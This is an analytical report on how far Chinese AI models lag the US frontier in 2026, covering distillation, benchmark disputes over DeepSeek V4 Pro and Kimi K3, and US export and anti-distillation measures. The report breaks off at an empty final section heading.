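DeepSeek made smaller versions of R1 by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers. These versions show which of R1's abilities remain in a smaller model. Scores are percentages, and sizes are active parameters.

| Model | Size | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
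| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Even the smallest student kept most of R1's ability on the easier mathematics test, but it scored only 34% in science, where guessing among four options would earn 25%. Mathematical technique seems to pass easily from one model to another, while factual knowledge seems to need a larger model to store it. V4 shows the same pattern. Its small version, Flash, has about a sixth of V4 Pro's total parameters. Flash scored 94.8% on a mathematics competition, compared with 95.2% for V4 Pro, but 34% on a test of factual recall, compared with 58%.

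Results on one or two tests therefore exaggerate the benefit of distillation. Epoch AI guessed that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The evidence for this estimate is thin. One of Epoch AI's examples is Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size with a sixth of the training data, but improvements other than distillation contributed to that result.

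Distillation also helps a follower catch up more than overtake. A follower can only copy a teacher model that already exists, and it needs time to collect the teacher's answers and train on them. To surpass the teacher, the student model has to learn by trial and error on problems the teacher can't solve, and the follower has to pay for that compute itself. A leader can also deny followers access to its best model by keeping it private or selling it only to selected customers.

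A developer close behind the leader needs a smaller breakthrough to get ahead, but observers disagree about whether Chinese developers are likely to make one. Epoch AI suggested that a shortage of compute encourages risky ideas, because a failed experiment wastes less compute when training runs are small, but thought richer labs were still more likely to find the important ones. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now Tencent's chief AI scientist, was hopeful about China's chances but said its researchers excelled at improving existing approaches and lacked the appetite for risk needed to invent the next one.

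### Why a tenfold gap doesn't mean a 15-month lag

Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed to reach any given level of ability. A developer with less compute can therefore wait until it can afford that level. Ho and colleagues estimated the speed of this process from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family the training recipe is the same and only the compute varies, so the scores show how much ability compute alone buys, a slope of $k = 0.168$ on their scale. Leading models improved by another 0.297 points a year that extra compute didn't explain. The compute needed for a fixed level of ability therefore fell each year by a factor of

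$$g = e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

Suppose a leader reaches some level today, and a follower has the same algorithms but $R$ times less compute. The follower gets there after

$$\text{lag in months} = 12 \times \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

With $R = 10$ and $g = 6$, the answer is 15.4 months, but the estimate of $g$ is very uncertain. Estimates from the three Llama families ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, and a variant of the method that used only the most efficient models gave ninefold.

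| Yearly fall in compute needed | Lag with 3 times less compute | Lag with 10 times less | Lag with 100 times less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12 months | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6-fold | 7 months | 15 months | 31 months |
| 9-fold | 6 months | 13 months | 25 months |
| 50-fold | 3 months | 7 months | 14 months |

Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months, less than half the 15 months in the example. Better algorithms alone could explain the shorter lag only if they improved about fiftyfold a year, which is the top of the range. If they improve sixfold a year, Chinese developers perform as if they had about a third of the leaders' compute instead of a tenth, and something else must account for the remaining factor of three.

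Distillation could account for the whole difference. Epoch AI expected it to yield roughly several-fold savings, and the sixfold figure excludes these because Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of that calculation. But the compute gap between individual models may also be less than tenfold, since spending on compute also covers experiments, products and serving users. The formula $6ND$, applied to V4 Pro's 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, gives about $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations for its main training. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is $6.6 \times 10^{25}$, about seven times as much. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a sevenfold gap means a lag of about 13 months. V4 Pro came out eight and a half months after GPT-5, and CAISI judged it about equally capable. On these rough figures, DeepSeek needed about half the compute that the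 trend in algorithms would predict.

US developers don't always use their compute well, either. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 took nearly 90 times as much compute to train as R1, yet it scored slightly lower on Epoch's index. Few comparisons are as extreme, because reasoning training was new at the time and gave unusually large gains. The measured lag is also shorter than the real one if Chinese developers tune their models to public tests or US companies delay their releases. However, the example's 15-month lag assumes that both sides have the same algorithms. US companies keep many of theirs secret, which should make the lag longer. Distillation probably accounts for the largest share of the difference, but nobody has measured each factor's contribution.

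### DeepSeek V4 Pro: three to six months behind, or eight?

DeepSeek estimated that V4 Pro was three to six months behind the frontier on standard reasoning tests. On those tests, V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which were then four to five months old, and fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 1 May 2026, a week after the release, CAISI published an estimate of about eight months, based on nine benchmarks in five fields. It called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested.

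| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 |
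| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 |

V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and one of the two science tests. It was far behind in hacking, abstract reasoning and PortBench, where models rewrite software tools in a different programming language. The mathematics scores are less impressive than they look, because every model in the table scored above 90% on those tests, which leaves little room for differences between them. On Apex, a harder set of mathematics problems reported in *DeepSeek-V4*, V4 Pro scored 38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61%.

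Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, objected that most of the gap came from three questionable tests. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so outsiders can't inspect it. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of the hacking test and estimated the rest, and it scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. These three of the nine benchmarks account for half the result, because CAISI counts the five fields equally and hacking and abstract reasoning have only one test each.

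The complaint about private tests is the weakest of these, because keeping a test private stops developers from tuning their models to it, though critics then have to trust CAISI about what it contains. CAISI did score ARC-AGI-2 differently, but it did so for every model in its comparison. The complaint that the hacking test was only partial is stronger, but V4 Pro would have had to do much better on the missing tasks to come close to GPT-5.5's 71%.

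Florian Brand and Nathan Lambert had a stronger objection to the way CAISI and Epoch AI run their tests. Both give models a few simple tools and a fixed budget of tokens, while programmers use AI through elaborate software that the models have trained with. This holds US models back too, so it distorts the measured lag only if it lowers one side's scores more. It may lower Chinese models' scores more. On SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek's report gives V4 Pro 80.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 80.8%, but in CAISI's set-up V4 Pro scored almost seven points lower and Claude less than two points lower. CAISI checked for errors in how it ran V4 Pro by reproducing DeepSeek's own GPQA result. Brand thinks the gap between open and closed models is smaller than Lambert does.

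The two estimates are compatible because they cover different fields. A gap of three to six months is plausible for the reasoning and coding tests that developers usually report, and Brand and Lambert read Epoch AI's index as showing a gap of three to seven months since R1. CAISI's estimate of eight months includes fields where V4 Pro was much weaker, such as hacking, which matters more for catastrophic risk than competition mathematics does.

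CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the US model closest to it in ability and price, on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, V4 Pro's cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

### Is the gap widening?

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasted CAISI's chart, on which the score gap between the US and Chinese trend lines grows, with Artificial Analysis's index, on which the gap stayed roughly constant. CAISI's text describes a US lead that tends to be about eight months. The score gap can grow while the lead in months stays the same if progress is speeding up, because eight months of faster progress adds more points.

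Tang Jie, Z.ai's co-founder and chief AI scientist, had argued in January that the gap might actually be widening, because US companies had many unreleased models. Z.ai had just listed its shares, so he had little reason to exaggerate the American lead. But unreleased models would hide a widening gap only if US companies were holding them back for longer than before. If they used to wait two months and now wait four, a steady measured lag of seven months would hide an increase in the real lag from nine months to 11, assuming that Chinese companies release their models at once.

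Public data can't show whether the overall compute gap between US and Chinese developers changed. Epoch AI guessed in April that it had not changed much, but expected that it might grow as US companies opened data centres with millions of chips. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council, gave another reason to expect a wider gap: US companies were using their own AI to develop the next models faster.

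## July and August 2026: Kimi K3 and the dispute over parity

In mid-July 2026 the gap between US and Chinese models seemed to shrink to weeks. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Axios declared the US lead gone in *China just erased America's AI lead*. A week earlier, the research firm SemiAnalysis had called Chinese labs "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then the strongest public model, until early 2027.

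K3 was less powerful than Fable 5, as Moonshot said at the launch. Estimates of how far behind it was ranged from a few weeks to about six months.

### What Moonshot built

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and 1 trillion for Moonshot's K2 models. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, a router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, and about 104 billion parameters are active in total. Moonshot published the weights and a technical report on 27 July (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*).

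The number of active parameters gives a rough idea of the training compute. The formula $6ND$ gives about $6.2 \times 10^{11}$ operations per training token, twice as many as for V4 Pro. If Moonshot used as many tokens as DeepSeek did for V4 Pro (33 trillion), the main training took about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations. That would be five times Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking, released eight months earlier, and about a third of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5.

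Moonshot also says it gets more out of each operation. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), puts the gain in efficiency over K2 at about 2.5 times and credits better training data and several changes to the architecture, including these two:

- Kimi Delta Attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, where ordinary attention stores an entry for every earlier token. This makes texts of up to a million tokens much cheaper to process.
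- Attention Residuals let each layer choose which earlier layers' results to draw on. Normally a layer receives the sum of them all.

A 2.5-fold gain in about a year is smaller than the sixfold yearly trend that Ho and colleagues estimated, though Moonshot may have measured something narrower. A good part of K3's improvement probably came from extra compute, so ingenuity did not simply replace chips.

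The source of Moonshot's chips is disputed. In response to K3, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, praised Moonshot's small team (the company has about 300 employees) and pointed out that Chinese companies can easily rent chips outside China. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had used Nvidia's GB300 chips, which fall under the export controls, and had distilled Fable 5.

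Late in K3's development, an early version of the model also did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Faster kernels let researchers run more experiments on the same hardware, which matters a lot to a company short of it.

### The evidence for near-parity

Axios relied mainly on Arena's user votes. K3 scored 1,679 points in Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building web pages), ahead of Fable 5 with 1,631 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,618, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. K3 was the first Chinese model to lead that ranking. By Arena's formula, users should prefer K3's page to Fable 5's about 57% of the time.

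A broader measure also placed K3 near the top. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third on 17 July and judged it comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, gives the scores to one decimal place: 59.9 for Fable 5, 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 57.1 for K3 and 55.7 for Opus 4.8. The next open-weight model, GLM-5.2, had 51.1. (These scores are on version 4.1 of the index. Artificial Analysis has revised the index since then, so later scores are not directly comparable.)

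Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Its wins were spread unevenly across fields.

| Field | Benchmarks | K3 beat Opus 4.8 | K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol | K3 beat Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Agentic and office work | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vision | 12 | 12 | 6 | 3 |

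Half of K3's 12 wins over Fable 5 were by one point or less, which could be chance. K3 won by more than three points on only three tests, whereas Fable 5 did so on 14. K3's result against GPT-5.6 Sol is more impressive, because OpenAI had released that model just a week before.

Some features of the comparison favoured K3. Three of the tests are Moonshot's own. Moonshot ran K3 and most of the other models at maximum effort. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On Kimi K3* that this favours a model that needs many tokens to do well. When Fable 5 refused a request under its usage policy, the weaker Opus 4.8 could answer instead, so some of Fable 5's scores may understate its ability.

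The choice of tests matters more than any of this. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a regression analysis by a pseudonymous Substack author, points out that 24 of the 35 tests are vision or agentic tests, while none covers hacking, biology or chemistry, and none is a serious test of mathematics. The author accepts that K3 is level with the US leaders at coding but thinks the list can't support a claim about overall ability.

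### Hacking and hard mathematics

UK AISI and CAISI, the UK and US government testers, filled one of these gaps on 23 July, a week after the launch. They ran two hacking tests on K3 and found that it performed well below the best US models but above GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking.

| Test | Best US models (average) | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
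| ExploitBench, tasks completed at the highest level | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Simulated attack on a company network, average step reached out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

K3 finished the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable US models finished it in six and seven. The agencies estimate that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. But the testers gave the models initial access to the simulated network, which has no active defenders.

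The agencies called the assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited their tests, and they based their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, so the table reflects capabilities that ordinary customers of the US companies can't fully use.

Even so, K3 probably trailed some older US models too. On 8 July CAISI had published ExploitBench scores of 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Opus 4.8, the two models that Artificial Analysis considered comparable to K3. K3 scored 32.2%. The set-ups may have differed slightly, since GLM-5.2 scored three points lower in the earlier assessment than in K3's, but correcting for that would widen K3's deficit.

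The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the weakness. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a developer that trained on Claude's answers would get few about hacking. But K3 was also weak in mathematics, which Anthropic has no reason to block. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems, Epoch AI measured about 39% for K3, while some US models scored close to 90%.

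A general weakness in long, difficult reasoning would account for both results. The security company Irregular found something similar in its own hacking tests. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests that K3 still lags less in knowledge than in staying reliable and efficient over long operations. K3 did solve tasks in one long-horizon suite on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed US models first solved tasks in that suite in early 2026, so K3 was only months behind them on this test.

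### From weeks to half a year

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made the boldest estimate in his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". He wrote that a gap of six to eight months between the US and China had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", as quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

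The Artificial Analysis index gives roughly that answer. scaling01 took the US models just below and just above K3 on the index and counted the days since each came out. Opus 4.8 was 49 days older than K3 and Fable 5 was 37 days older. K3's score was a third of the way from one to the other, so

$$\text{lag} = 49 - \frac{57.1 - 55.7}{59.9 - 55.7} \times (49 - 37) = 45 \text{ days}$$

or about a month and a half.

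The same method gives a very different result on Epoch AI's index. From the benchmark results available at the time, scaling01 estimated K3's score there at 155.5, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2. That estimate falls between the scores of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Comparing the two countries' long-term trend lines gives a lag of 6.1 months.

The choice of index therefore changed the answer threefold. Agentic tasks and short coding problems, which K3 was very good at, carry 58% of the weight in the Artificial Analysis index. The estimate on Epoch's scale included FrontierMath, factual recall and chess puzzles, and Epoch's method also accounts for how hard each test is. If the trends continued, Chinese models would overtake US ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but never on Epoch's.

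Both figures leave out Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April and made available only to selected organisations. Anthropic's staff had been using a version since 24 February, almost five months before K3 came out. scaling01 put Mythos Preview at 161 on Epoch's scale, well above K3, so on this evidence the lag behind the true frontier was probably at least five months. scaling01's trend line for Chinese models reaches 161 in March 2027, close to what Fortune's analysts had expected before K3 appeared.

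Before the weights came out, Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he thought the gap had fallen from a debated six to nine months to "say 3-5 months". His estimate was an overall judgement based on the launch material and K3's high places in several rankings, all of which are weighted towards coding and office work. He also thought that distillation had contributed little, and that K3 should make people take the possibility of China leading outright more seriously.

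Mowshowitz thought K3 was at least four months behind and probably six, because he expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. He also relayed the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that K3's pretraining (the main stage of training, before the model learns to follow instructions and reason) was about eight months behind. On that view, Moonshot had caught up faster in the later stages of training, where distillation helps most.

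Neither government agency published a lag in months for K3. The UK's AISI had measured two earlier models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found open-weight models four to seven months behind at hacking, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI warned that the narrower gap didn't show whether open models would soon repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

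| Estimate | Lag | Model tested | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk | weeks | K3 | comparison with recently released US models |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | K3 | mostly agentic and coding tasks |
| Lambert | 3 to 5 months | K3 | judgement from rankings and launch material |
| scaling01, Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months | K3 | a wider mix, with hard mathematics |
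| Mowshowitz | at least 4 months, probably 6 | K3 | benchmarks, marked down for practical use |
| AISI | 4 to 7 months | GLM-5.2, V4 Pro | hacking only |
| CAISI | about 6 months | GLM-5.2 | nine tests in four fields |

The most believable estimate of K3's lag in general capability is four to six months. The estimates of weeks are about right for building web pages and some office work, but K3 was too far behind in hacking and hard mathematics to have reached parity.

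It is less clear whether K3 broke the trend. On the Artificial Analysis index, it was about a month and a half closer to the US than the trend line predicted. Mowshowitz noted that its preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the Chinese trend line. He attributed many of the gains to the model's size and doubted that Moonshot could soon increase it that much again. scaling01 suspected that part of the apparent catch-up came from US companies holding back finished models because they were unsure what regulators would allow.

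### Why Moonshot stopped selling subscriptions

On 19 July, three days after the launch, Moonshot suspended new subscriptions. PYMNTS's *Moonshot Halts New Kimi K3 Subscriptions as Demand Overwhelms Compute* quoted a company post that said, "Our GPUs are feeling it." TechNode (2026) reported that requests in the first 48 hours had brought Moonshot's computers close to capacity, and that the company reserved the available capacity for existing subscribers. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out*, Moonshot planned to reopen gradually and to sell separate memberships for programming and for other uses to spread the load. Developers could still pay to use K3 through its API.

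The total compute used to serve a model grows for as long as people use it. Producing a token takes about $2N$ operations, a third of the $6N$ needed to train on one. Serving therefore uses as much compute as the main training once users have consumed three times as many tokens as the model trained on. If K3 trained on 33 trillion tokens, serving would match that training compute at about 100 trillion tokens.

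Timing also makes it harder to serve a model with few chips. A developer can let a training run take an extra month, but users expect answers within seconds, and many ask at once.

K3's size adds to the problem. Even at about four bits per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Five Nvidia B300 chips, with 288 gigabytes of memory each, could hold the model but would have little room left for users' conversations. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips working together.

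K3 was not the cheap alternative that earlier Chinese models had been. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for it, up from $4 for K2.6. Artificial Analysis calculated that K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.04 and about half of Opus 4.8's $1.80. Two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cost $0.32 and $0.04.

Lambert thought that Chinese labs had benefited from having fewer users, because they could put more of their compute into training. A popular model takes that advantage away, because Moonshot has to serve subscribers with chips it could have used to train K3's successor, unless the subscribers pay enough for it to rent more.

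Publishing the weights partly relieves Moonshot's shortage of serving capacity. Cloud companies anywhere can then serve K3 on their own chips, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explained. Customers can get the model even when Moonshot has no capacity left, though much of the revenue may go to the chips' owners. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former government adviser, thought the shortage was one reason Beijing allowed such open releases, which would make the releases an unintended result of the export controls.

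The controls may therefore have affected capacity more than quality. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*, Fedasiuk considered the gap in quality almost closed. He argued that the controls had slowed the expansion of China's AI but had not stopped its development, and that the rivalry was becoming one over infrastructure. SemiAnalysis's remark about compute-poor labs is also easier to support as a statement about capacity than about quality.

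A benchmark can't detect this kind of shortage, because testing a model takes only a few copies at a time, while a company that wants AI agents to do its research needs thousands running at once. K3 was about as good as Fable 5 at writing kernels, but Anthropic could run many more copies of its model.

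## September to December 2026: new limits on overseas chips and distillation

Chips rented abroad and answers from American models had helped Chinese developers stay close to the frontier with less compute. In autumn 2026 the US government acted against both. On 8 September three federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On 19 November a Commerce Department rule began restricting large-scale Chinese use of advanced US chips in other countries. A week later Reuters reported delays at one leading Chinese developer and possible delays at another.

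### The accusations against six companies

The White House had made a similar accusation in April. OpenAI and Anthropic had already complained about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Just Security quotes a disclosure in which OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect US models' answers automatically and hid behind third-party routers to get around OpenAI's access restrictions.

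NSA, CISA and FBI's September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list. The agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Much of the access came through grey-market resellers called "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When a US company blocked one route, software switched to another.

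The agencies say DeepSeek used Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, among other US models, to train V3 and R1. But Claude 3.7 came out a month after R1, and GPT-5 seven months after it, so DeepSeek can't have trained the original V3 or R1 on either. The agencies may have meant later versions, such as V3.2, but then those two models are no evidence of how DeepSeek made its breakthrough in January 2025. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which the agencies also list, were available early enough to have been used.

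The agencies wrote that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3. This is possible, but Anthropic had released Fable 5 only 37 days before K3's launch. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it could have used Fable 5's answers only in the last weeks of training. That fits Ryan Greenblatt's view that K3 was further behind in pretraining than in later stages.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the distilled data. If they meant the price of the data, the omission is probably small. At Moonshot's price for K3, $15 per million output tokens, a billion tokens cost $15,000. Even the 100 billion tokens that Epoch AI thought MiniMax might have taken from Claude would cost $1.5 million. A developer that distills saves more on research, because the US company has already paid to develop a model that can produce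 the data.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless", as Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reported.

### How much distillation explains

On 17 November Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). It shows that distillation from US models is common and often quite open. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. Government documents encourage distillation to make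 AI cheaper for manufacturers, but don't direct companies to use American models.

Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models. US officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment.

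The dispute is now mostly about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason for the narrower gap. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly attributed much of China's "apparent progress" to capabilities extracted from American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Fortune that Chinese labs had found much more efficient ways to process long texts because they had less compute.

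The cases Reuters described are good evidence that distillation is widespread, but most involve small models and a few thousand training examples. They don't show how much of K3's or DeepSeek V4's ability came from US models. The best test is what happens when Chinese developers can no longer get answers from them.

### Defences against distillation

The agencies recommended that US developers do three things:

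- Look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately use their full allowance, or subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could generate.
- Subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the data is worth less.
- Share information with cloud companies and resellers, because a campaign spread over many providers may look harmless to each of them.

Token volume alone won't reveal a distillation campaign. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that one DeepSeek model handled about 85 trillion tokens in 30 days on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. A campaign using ten billion tokens would be about 0.01% of that.

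Changing the answers could do more damage than blocking an account, because a blocked customer knows to find another route, while one who receives slightly worse answers may train on them for weeks. However, the agencies wrote that Chinese companies already check the quality of what they collect to detect such measures. A program can easily reject a wrong answer in mathematics or code, but not poor reasoning that reaches the right answer. The method also has a drawback for US companies, because they will give worse answers to some honest customers whose accounts they wrongly suspect.

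In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted in May that the government's plan would worry Chinese labs. The House report points to another weakness: American firms are themselves helping to supply data for Chinese models. Tighter control of accounts at OpenAI or Anthropic would not stop that.

### The rule on overseas data centres

Until November, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it couldn't import. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrows that exception.

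Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced US chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing a "significant volume" of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Chinese group can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Officials will decide applications case by case, which is less strict than the presumption of denial in the 2022 controls.

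The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), counted across one data centre or several linked ones. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it has a TPP of about 15,800, and the threshold is

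$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ chips}$$

Newer chips have a higher TPP, so fewer of them reach the threshold.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which calculate as fast as H200s but have slower links between chips. The main training would have taken nearly five months on 760 of them, instead of under two. Assuming Moonshot used as much data for K3 as DeepSeek did for V4 Pro, K3's main training took $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which would take about two and a half years on the same 760 chips. A developer that stays below the threshold can run experiments and train a model like V3, but it can't train a successor to K3 in a useful time.

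A company can stay under the threshold more easily when serving users than when training a model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running K3, so 760 chips are enough for about 11 groups of that size. It could also rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres. This works for serving because each group of chips can answer its own users, but training requires the chips to exchange data constantly.

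Data centres that already provided more than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Data centres that start serving Chinese customers later also need one. The rule also requires a separate licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts US companies that report their shipments. Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI's trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

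The rule still leaves Chinese developers several ways to get compute:

- **Direct purchases.** A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows licensed sales of some US chips to China, up to half the number of the same product that the seller ships to US customers. The H200 qualifies for case-by-case review, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.
- **Recommender systems.** Online shops and social media companies can still use overseas chips to choose what to show their customers. Alibaba and ByteDance both have businesses of this kind and also develop frontier models, so inspectors would have to check what their chips are doing.
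- **Hidden customers.** The duty to get a licence depends on knowing who the customer is. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre on Alibaba's behalf, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).
- **Chinese chips.** The rule doesn't stop Chinese companies from training on hardware made at home.

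The terms may also change, because BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS counts linked data centres.

### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

On 26 November, The Business Times carried a Reuters report on the first effects. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, that month but had not done so. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The company had then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects its major releases to come 12 or more months apart, instead of six, if it loses all its overseas compute.

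Z.ai's model was already behind schedule within days of the overseas chip rule taking effect, so the rule can hardly have caused the original delay. The delay is the best evidence so far that the defences against distillation work, but it is thin evidence, because it rests on one anonymous person's account and large models often come out late for other reasons. DeepSeek's V4, for example, was late after the company tried to move its training to Huawei chips. Moonshot's estimate depends on a complete loss of overseas compute, which a rule with case-by-case licences may not cause.

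Longer intervals between releases would increase the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose a developer is five months behind on the day of a release. If its next model arrives six months later, the lag grows to 11 months before it falls again, and averages eight. If the next model takes 12 months, the lag grows to 17 months and averages 11. China's lag would grow less if other Chinese developers released strong models in between, but many of them rent chips abroad too.

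The Business Times also reported that Asian data centre operators were approaching US clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 had fallen 7% since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour.

### Progress despite the limits

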